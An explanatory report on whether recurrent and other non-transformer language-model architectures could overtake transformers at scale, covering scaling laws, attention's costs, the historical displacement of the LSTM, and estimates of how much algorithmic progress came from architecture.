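# Have non-transformer sequence architectures threatened to leapfrog transformers at scale?

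## What would count as leapfrogging the transformer?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since 2017 nearly every leading one has been a transformer, a network that moves information between positions in a text by an operation called attention. Attention requires much more computation as texts grow longer, so researchers have proposed replacements that they expected to scale better. Whether any of these could overtake the transformer, and whether one developer could pull far ahead by finding such a design first, depends on what "better" means and how one measures it.

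### Prediction, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. During training, a model goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.1 would have a loss of about 2.3. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

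The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the number of training tokens, D. Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOPs per parameter per token, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

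Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks (the "experts"), so developers quote both total and active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total and uses about 17 billion of them on any one token. Training compute scales with the active count, while the memory needed to hold the model scales with the total. Both transformers and their rivals can use experts, so the released models in a headline comparison often differ in their use of experts as well as attention.

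### How attention works and what it costs

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what the current token needs from the rest of the text, a key encodes what a given token has to offer, and the value is the information that gets passed along. The layer compares the current query with the key of each token so far, turns the match scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

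Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A strong match therefore dominates the result, no matter how far back in the text it is.

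Attention is called quadratic because the number of comparisons it makes grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each pass of attention, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion, or 10,000 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues give the computation in an attention layer as proportional to n²·d, where n is the length of the text and d is the width of the network's vectors, and that in a recurrent layer as proportional to n·d². On these figures, attention needs less computation than recurrence while n is smaller than d, as it usually was for the single sentences used in 2017, so the quadratic growth becomes a problem only on long texts.

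Generating text also takes more memory as the text gets longer. A model writes one token at a time and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values at every step, the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cache size for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model serving a single user. With 32 parallel attention units ("heads"), 128 numbers per key and per value, and a text of about 32,000 tokens, the cache holds 268 million numbers, which take up 512 mebibytes. Developers can shrink the cache by a fixed factor, but under full attention it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

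Recurrent models avoid both problems. A recurrent model reads the sequence in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size, called its state. Each new token updates the state, and the model makes its prediction from the state alone. The work per token is the same at position one million as at position ten, so the total grows in proportion to length, and there is no cache to store. The recurrent layer that Merrill and colleagues used in place of most attention layers needs about one mebibyte, whatever the length of the text. However, a state of fixed size cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry, so the model has to compress them.

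Older recurrent networks also left parallel hardware idle during training, because their updates had to run one after another even though the whole text was already available. The newer designs, including linear attention and state-space models, use simpler updates that a chip can process in parallel during training.

A pure challenger is a language model with no attention layers that compare individual tokens. A hybrid uses recurrent or linear-attention layers for most of its depth and keeps attention in the rest. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. The 12 attention layers can still look up individual tokens. The model's KV cache still grows, but only those 12 layers contribute to it.

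### Three ways to win

A rival could beat the transformer by reaching a lower loss for the same training compute. This advantage matters most for who has the strongest model, because a developer could use the saved compute for a larger run. FLOPs are an imperfect measure of this advantage, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that some valuable advances cut training time and energy without changing the FLOP count. A design that needs fewer FLOPs can also fail to save time or energy if it runs inefficiently on real chips.

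A rival could also be more efficient at inference, when people use the finished model. Recurrent layers should have this advantage on long texts because their memory stays the same size. Published speed comparisons need careful reading, though. Ling 2.5's developers reported that their hybrid, which has roughly a trillion parameters, had 3.5 times the throughput of the similarly large Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens. Raschka notes that the two models differ in active parameters and much else, so the figure compares two complete systems and cannot be credited to the recurrent layers.

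A rival could also leapfrog the transformer by doing something it cannot. Merrill and colleagues contrast recall, retrieving an exact item from earlier in the text, with state tracking, following a situation through a sequence of updates. Their example of state tracking is the shell game, in which a player has to know which cup hides the ball after a long series of swaps. Attention is well suited to recall and poorly suited to long chains of swaps, while the opposite is true of some recurrent designs.

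None of these wins implies the others. A pure challenger might match a transformer's loss and need far less compute to run, yet still fail to copy a serial number from page three of a contract. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on such a lookup, so failing at them barely raises the average loss. Whether an architecture "beats transformers" can therefore depend on which of the three is measured.

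### Coefficients, exponents and the compute-equivalent gain

For the first kind of win there is a standard tool. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a formula, or scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model, used a similar amount of compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of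 1.99. A fair comparison between architectures therefore has to let each one divide its compute well between model size and training data.

If developers divide the budget optimally, the loss depends only on compute. The excess loss, the part above E, is then K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) contains the derivation. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, γ is about 0.15.

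A new architecture can improve K, the coefficient, or γ, the exponent. Because the exponents are small, a modest change in a coefficient causes a larger change in the resources needed. Merrill and colleagues describe a k-fold cut in B as a k-fold saving in resources, but the formula gives a token saving of k^(1/β) at a fixed model size. With β at 0.28, lowering B by a tenth cuts the tokens needed by nearly a third.

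Researchers usually measure such savings as a compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Researchers measure how well the improved system does with training compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to do equally well. The gain is C′/C. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not equal five times the compute overall, and the same caution applies to architectures that do especially well on one kind of text.

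Gundlach and colleagues turned this single number into a function of scale. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C), where f may be constant or change as C grows. In an invented example, the transformer's excess loss is 40/C^0.10. Rival P has the same exponent and a coefficient of 37.3, about 7% lower. Rival Q has a much worse coefficient, 112.7, but a better exponent, 0.125. Each rival's saving is C divided by the compute it needs to match the transformer's excess loss. For P the saving is (40/37.3)^10, or about 2, at every scale. For Q it is about (C/10¹⁸)^0.2, which grows with C.

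| Transformer's training compute (FLOPs) | Transformer's excess loss | Gain from P (better coefficient) | Gain from Q (better exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.63 | 2× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | 0.40 | 2× | 2.5× |
| 10²² | 0.25 | 2× | 6.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.16 | 2× | 16× |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 2× | 40× |

A laboratory that ran its tests at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would pick P and drop Q. That would be the wrong choice for a run at 10²⁴, because Q reaches the transformer's loss at that scale with about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, while P needs 5 × 10²³. But extrapolating from small models can also overstate Q's advantage. If Q's true exponent were 0.12 and the two curves still met at 10¹⁸, its gain at 10²⁴ would be 10× instead of 16×. An error of 0.005 in the estimated exponent would have removed more than a third of the predicted gain.

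### Speed, margin and who holds it

A new architecture would leapfrog the transformer if a newcomer used it to overtake the leading models quickly, and by a margin their developers could not soon match. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain in compute efficiency equals about six months of compute growth, and a sixteenfold gain about two years. The actual lead would be shorter in both cases, since the incumbents are also improving their methods. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years are rare in the history of technology, and ten years at this rate would be a gain of over a millionfold. A newcomer would need far less to threaten the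 incumbents, and a two-year jump would be plenty if they could not copy the design in the meantime.

Because of that last condition, it matters who holds the gain. Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer, so anyone with the hardware could build one. A published architecture can spread throughout a field without giving any developer a lasting lead. If one company kept the same gain secret, the effect would be like multiplying its computing budget, and outsiders might learn of the gain only from the finished model.

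This possibility bears on an old dispute over whether AI progress will be continuous. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought an acceleration spread across the economy was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself and so usually comes first. One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may rest on something simple enough to discover in one step. AI Impacts finds this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps were still rare. But AI Impacts also thinks that a single party could arguably gain a decisive advantage only through a large discontinuity, which makes it worth checking where one could come from.

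Cases like Q make architecture a natural candidate. Gundlach and colleagues observe that a gain which grows with scale may look modest in small experiments, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Whoever paid for the large run would find out first, while everyone else would have only small-scale results that gave no warning. The research organisation Forethought draws nearly the opposite lesson in its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. It argues that as budgets rise, such a gain becomes so large that even a clumsy implementation reveals it, so the secret gets harder to keep once several laboratories can afford to test for it.

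## How did the transformer displace the LSTM?

The field has changed its leading architecture once before. Between 2017 and 2019, the transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber devised in the mid-1990s. The transformer won by a wide margin, but the evidence is mixed on how much of that margin came from the architecture itself.

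### The LSTM's gates

An LSTM layer carries two vectors from one token to the next: a cell, which serves as its longer-term memory, and an output, which it also passes to the rest of the network. Three gates control the cell. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer multiplies into another vector, so a 0 blocks an entry and a 1 lets it through. If xₜ is the current token and yₜ₋₁ is the layer's previous output, every gate has the form

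gate = σ(Wxₜ + Ryₜ₋₁ + b)

The network learns W, R and b separately for each gate, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer also computes some new content, zₜ, from the same two inputs. It then updates the cell c and produces its output:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

yₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate i sets how much new content to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell to pass to the rest of the network. An entry keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens if the forget gate stays at 0.99, but practically none if it stays at 0.9.

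The original LSTM had no forget gate. Later researchers added one to let the network reset its memory, and it proved to be one of the most important parts. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard version with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants was significantly better, which suggested that rearranging the gates further would bring little improvement.

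The LSTM's main practical weakness comes from the term Ryₜ₋₁, which makes every gate depend on the previous output. The layer can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499, so graphics chips (GPUs), which get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, sit partly idle during training. Developers compensated by training on many texts in parallel, but, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip together. An attention layer needs only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is.

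LSTM translation models were slow to train. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes a four-layer LSTM translator with each layer on its own GPU, so that a layer could pass on its result and start on the next word. Four more GPUs handled the choice of output words, and training still took about ten days. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reports that translation models typically needed days to weeks of GPU time, which made a thorough search for good settings too expensive for most people.

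### Attention as an addition to recurrence

Attention was introduced to machine translation to fix a weakness in recurrent networks. Early neural translators used one recurrent network, the encoder, to read the source sentence and another, the decoder, to write the translation. The encoder had to pack the whole sentence into a single fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this vector was a bottleneck (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014), so they kept the encoder's output at every source word. Before writing each new word, their decoder scored these outputs for relevance and used the scores to compute a weighted sum, much as a transformer does.

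On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation overlaps with human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The translator without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more.

Others soon built on the idea. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU over systems without attention. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes GNMT, which had eight LSTM layers each in the encoder and decoder, with attention between them. In side-by-side human ratings of simple sentences, it made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's existing phrase-based translator. Its developers also rerouted the attention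 connection so that more of the layers could run in parallel, which suggests that hardware was already shaping these designs.

### The 2017 results

Attention was therefore already standard when Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in June 2017. They removed the recurrence and used only attention to move information between words. They compared their models with the best published systems on two translation tests and estimated each system's training compute. Some of the published systems were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models.

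| System | English–German BLEU | English–German training (FLOPs) | English–French BLEU | English–French training (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM with attention) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
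| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer won both tests, but how much compute it saved depends a lot on the comparison. On German, the base model beat the GNMT ensemble with a 55th of the compute, while the big model used exactly as much as a single GNMT and scored 3.8 points higher. On French, the base model lost to every rival in the table. The big model beat the single models with about a fifth to a sixth of their compute, and the ensembles with about a fiftieth. Comparing with ensembles makes the saving look larger, because each ensemble used about eight times as much compute as its single model and gained less than two points. The table doesn't give a proper compute-equivalent gain, because no two systems in it have the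 same score.

The FLOP figures also depend on how long the GPUs ran, as well as how much arithmetic they did. The big transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹ is what eight GPUs would do in 3.5 days at about 9.5 trillion operations a second each, and the base model's figure matches the same rate over 12 hours. The estimate for a design that left chips idle would therefore be higher than the number of operations it performed.

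### Better-trained recurrent networks

Vaswani and colleagues had combined their new architecture with newer training methods. Within a year, another Google team, including two of the transformer's inventors, tested how much those methods mattered. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the competing systems in the same software, trained them on the same data, and gave the recurrent translator the techniques that had accompanied the transformer. These included several attention heads instead of one, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), and label smoothing (which discourages overconfident predictions).

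The upgraded LSTM system, RNMT+, scored 41.00 on English–French against 40.73 for the big transformer, and 28.49 against 27.94 on English–German. These results are close to a tie, whereas the older GNMT had scored about 2 and 4 points lower. Chen and colleagues then removed the techniques one at a time. Without multiple heads, the transformer fell to 39.83 and RNMT+ to 40.44. Without layer normalisation, neither could be trained. On these tests, most of the transformer's apparent lead in quality came from improvements that an LSTM could also use. RNMT+ still relied on attention between its encoder and decoder, so its scores don't show that recurrence alone could match the transformer.

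The transformer's hardware advantage didn't transfer to RNMT+, an LSTM system. Chen and colleagues trained RNMT+ on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16. Both needed about 120 hours on French, so RNMT+ used twice the GPU time. It needed slightly fewer operations per sentence pair (28.1 billion against 31.2 billion in the forward pass), but each GPU processed only 30 pairs a second, compared with 50 for the transformer. Multiplying operations per pair by pairs per second shows roughly how fully each system used the hardware. A GPU running RNMT+ did about 54% as much useful arithmetic per second as one running the transformer.

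Chen and colleagues also swapped the halves of the two systems. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 and the opposite pairing scored 39.92, so the transformer was the better encoder and the recurrent network the better decoder, at least for single sentences. The best system in the study was another hybrid, which added transformer layers on top of a recurrent encoder and scored 41.67. A year later, *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) still described the transformer as much faster to train but only slightly better than recurrent models.

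### From sentences to long texts

The transformer had its largest effect outside translation. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were transformers trained on large collections of ordinary text and then adapted to particular tasks. OpenAI followed in 2019 with GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. The transformer took over in about two and a half years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) listed five models to illustrate the state of the art in January 2020, and all five were transformers.

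The independent researcher Stephen Merity thought the field had moved too fast. In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019), he trained a four-layer LSTM with one small attention head on a single GPU in about a day. The model predicted the next character in 100 million characters of Wikipedia data and was scored in bits per character, which works like the training loss, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 1.330 without attention and 1.076 with the one head. Giving every layer a head improved the score only slightly, to 1.068, and more than doubled the training time. The transformers he listed scored between 1.11 and 0.99.

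The comparison is unfair to the LSTM without attention, because Merity reused the settings he had chosen for the version with four heads. Other researchers' LSTMs of about the same size had reached 1.195 and 1.146 with no attention at all. His LSTM with a single attention head still beat all of these, which suggests that some attention was very valuable and that a network could get most of the benefit while keeping its recurrence. But his model had only about 52 million parameters. GPT-2 was nearly 30 times as large, and his experiment did not test an LSTM at that size.

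Merity also blamed engineering. Fast, well-tuned software existed for the plain LSTM but not for its improved variants, and writing it for them was a project in itself. Once a method starts winning, researchers and chip companies put their effort into it, so its lead grows for reasons that have little to do with the original idea. He wondered what would have happened if the field had spent two years making LSTMs faster. Chen's figures support part of this complaint, since a well-trained LSTM was competitive in 2018. But better software could only have made each step faster, and the steps would still have had to run in order.

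Kaplan and colleagues provided the most informative comparison. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, in 1,024-token passages, and measured the loss at different positions. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the beginning of the passage but fell behind on later ones.

LSTMs predicted as well as transformers near the start of a passage because there was little to remember, and a fixed-size state could hold it. Further on, a transformer can go back to any earlier token directly, while an LSTM has only what its state has preserved through hundreds of updates. This also helps to reconcile these results with Chen's, because a sentence of a few dozen words is too short to reach the range where the LSTM struggled. Bahdanau and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2014, when their recurrent translator without attention failed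 mainly on long sentences.

The comparison doesn't show whether the LSTM's state was too small or the LSTM failed to learn to use it well. In an LSTM, the training signal has to travel back through every step between two positions, which makes distant connections hard to learn, whereas attention links any two positions in one step. The LSTMs were also a side experiment in a study of transformers. Merity's result suggests that adding one attention head would have narrowed the gap.

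At this length, the LSTM's theoretical advantage saved very little computation. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens with each other accounts for only about 5% of the computation in a transformer shaped like GPT-2 when it reads 1,024 tokens. Most of the rest grows in proportion to length, as it does in an LSTM. The transformer therefore used context better and trained faster for almost no extra computation. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger transformers improved more steeply as they read further into a passage. That would tend to widen the transformer's lead as models grew, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured a compute saving over the LSTM that did increase with scale.

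### Was it a leapfrog?

Eight people at Google invented the transformer, and the most prominent system it replaced, GNMT, was also Google's. One of the eight, Jakob Uszkoreit, had proposed replacing recurrence with attention, and the others turned his idea into a working design by trying what they describe as countless variants. Google published the design and shared its code, and by the end of 2018, at most 18 months later, OpenAI had used it to build GPT.

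Whether the transformer was a jump in the benchmark trend depends on which trend one uses. Among the single models in the table, the best English–German score had risen from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 by the time the transformer appeared. The big transformer added 2.4 points, or about 15 months of progress at that pace, and the same calculation for French gives about 17 months. These gains are noticeable, but far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare. The best German score among the ensembles had risen by only 0.06 in the eight months between GNMT and ConvS2S, so the transformer's lead over them would count as more than 20 years of progress, which is absurd. A trend this short is weak evidence either way.

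Chen and colleagues matched the transformer's translation quality within ten months, but its lead in language modelling lasted. The 2017 paper contained little evidence that it would, because it tested small models on translating short sentences, where the transformer's better use of long contexts hardly mattered. In this respect the transformer resembled an architecture with a better scaling exponent, whose advantage is hard to see in small runs. But its design was public, so several companies could do the larger runs that revealed its advantage.

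Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the episode in a debate about AI takeoff in late 2021. Yudkowsky, who expected progress to be more abrupt, asked whether the transformer was the kind of innovation that Christiano's gradual view ruled out. Christiano at first dismissed it as too small to count. After looking at the 2017 results, he estimated that the transformer had reduced compute about a hundredfold for German and tenfold for French, which surprised him and which he accepted as evidence against his view. He probably conceded too much on German, where even the comparison with the GNMT ensemble gives a 55-fold saving. He still expected such gains to shrink as more people worked on each problem, because a small team would find it harder to beat everyone else's combined effort. He also considered the transformer a modest conceptual step, since researchers had taken an LSTM with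 attention and removed the LSTM.

Yudkowsky expected more wins of that size, and thought the older methods would probably have stalled if scaled up even to the size of GPT. Christiano replied that almost any method fails far beyond the scale it was developed for, unless people keep adjusting it along the way. Kaplan and colleagues' results support Yudkowsky's view of plain LSTMs, which fell behind transformers well within a passage of ordinary length. They don't show what would have happened to LSTMs with attention, which were the transformer's real competitors in 2017 and which few people tried to scale after 2018.

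## How much of language-model progress came from architecture?

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer was one of many changes that reduced the compute needed to train language models. Developers also found better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training), divided compute more sensibly between model size and data, and collected better data. Estimates of the transformer's contribution range from about a 7× reduction in compute to more than 300×, largely because researchers disagree about whether the reduction grows with scale.

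### A statistical estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. For 231 of the models they knew the size, the amount of training data and the date. They then took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years went by:

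N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improved. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. A model from 2020 should therefore match one from 2018 that used eight times as much compute. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to a reduction of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues began their extrapolation in 2014, the first year for which they knew any model's training compute. Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure to 2012–2023, which is the span of the dataset.

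The 22,000× figure covers everything that lowered the loss apart from more parameters and more data, so it includes higher-quality data as well as better algorithms. It is also an extrapolation, since Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their dataset. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they credited this growth with 60 to 95% of the total improvement.

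The rate is uncertain because newer models also tended to be bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from that of compute. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho later reported Parker Whitfill's argument against this assumption in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Whitfill argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho considered this a potentially devastating objection to his own paper.

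To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues compared the 103 transformers in their data with 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They assumed that the transformer multiplied the loss by some constant below one. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, they estimated that the transformer cut the loss by 4.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, the estimates were 5.4% and 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×).

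Because such gains multiply, researchers usually compare them by their logarithms, so two successive tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain. On this measure, the transformer supplied about 20% of the 22,000× gain in the first version and 23% in the second, or roughly two years of progress at the average rate.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a very different number, writing that Ho and colleagues attributed a 60× gain to the transformer. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper has such an estimate, but both mention a 2020 calculation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. This is probably the source of the 60×. The 2014 system was an LSTM without attention, so the 61× also includes the benefit of adding attention to recurrent networks and three years of other improvements.

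The lower estimates come from a method that could hardly detect an advantage that grows with compute, because Ho and colleagues gave transformers and recurrent networks the same scaling exponents. The gain they calculated barely rises, from 8.4× at 10²² FLOPs to 9.6× at 10²⁵. Their fits with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out models about as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the transformer had a better coefficient or a better exponent.

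### Undoing the improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to answer this by running ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They removed or reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67× |
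| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such figures overstates what the improvements achieve together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 design, by reversing four of the changes at once. The individual savings multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer needed only 1.33× less compute than the retro one. They compare measuring each change separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run terribly because the parts don't fit, which would make the modern engine look more valuable than it was.

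They also trained an LSTM. At this small scale, the full move from the LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. They combined this with rough estimates from other people's work of 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76×, 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure.

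### A saving that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues proposed that most of the missing progress appears only in larger training runs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. With 1.9 subtracted as the irreducible loss, the fits were:

- Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 / C^0.093
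- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

Setting the two equal shows that if the LSTM uses compute C, the transformer's compute saving is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the saving. The saving was 7.9× at an excess loss of 3.4, 29× at the lower excess loss of 2.5, and about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so most of the change in exponent came with the transformer itself rather than with later refinements.

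They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of log gains |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixtures of experts and other refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row concerns how developers sized their models, not architecture. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of a growing compute budget go into parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that data should grow as fast as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula to calculate how much extra compute the earlier advice required, but they don't know how many developers followed it.

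Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×, and they suggest that data, tokenisation, untested innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. An earlier version came closer, extrapolating to more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOPs, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. Some of the drop since then reflects the lower compute level in the new calculation, but the fitted curves have changed too. Even a close match with Ho and colleagues would not have proved much, because their estimate is so uncertain.

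### Progress depends on the baseline

If an architecture's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older architecture it is compared with. Suppose developers had built the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only made it larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would have grown by about 63% a year. That growth comes entirely from LSTMs falling further behind as compute budgets rise. The mixture-of-experts transformer's advantage over a transformer without experts would have stayed at 2×, so that comparison would show no progress.

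This could explain why Ho and colleagues found such rapid progress even though most individual inventions seem to have saved little compute. Steve Byrnes accepts this explanation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. A commenter on his essay was less sure, because Ho and colleagues' dataset includes models from different years with similar compute. If the later models were no better, the commenter argued, a good statistical fit should have found no progress. But the commenter conceded that time and compute are so closely linked in the data that estimates of their separate effects are very noisy. Ho acknowledges in his own essay that statistical estimates like his tend to assume there are no such scale effects.

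A high rate of progress relative to the LSTM therefore doesn't imply that today's transformers leave comparable room for improvement. The gains also depend on how much compute is used for training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, all the algorithmic progress of the period could amount to only about 20×, compared with 32× from a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

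### How firm is the LSTM comparison?

The largest number in this account, 352×, comes from extending the curves by more than four orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower. It ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they kept the coefficients fixed instead. The second range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent that way also changes the losses in the region they measured. But even the first range spans a factor of 74. In both tests, the transformer and the rebalancing of data made up most of the total.

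The gap could quite possibly be 25% wider or narrower than measured, because the LSTM may not have performed as well as it could. Gundlach and colleagues used a single LSTM layer at every size, while their transformers grew deeper as well as wider and reached 16 layers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and only about 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. The researchers kept to one layer because two-layer LSTMs did worse in their tests and had a poorer exponent. But GNMT used eight LSTM layers in both its encoder and its decoder in 2016, so a deep LSTM can be made to work with enough care.

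The training signal in their LSTM also ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn connections between distant words. But the experiment may have understated the transformer's advantage, because every model read passages of just 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that advantage mainly on later tokens in much longer passages. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates at each model size, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve how LSTMs scale. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers and has put very little work into doing the same for LSTMs.

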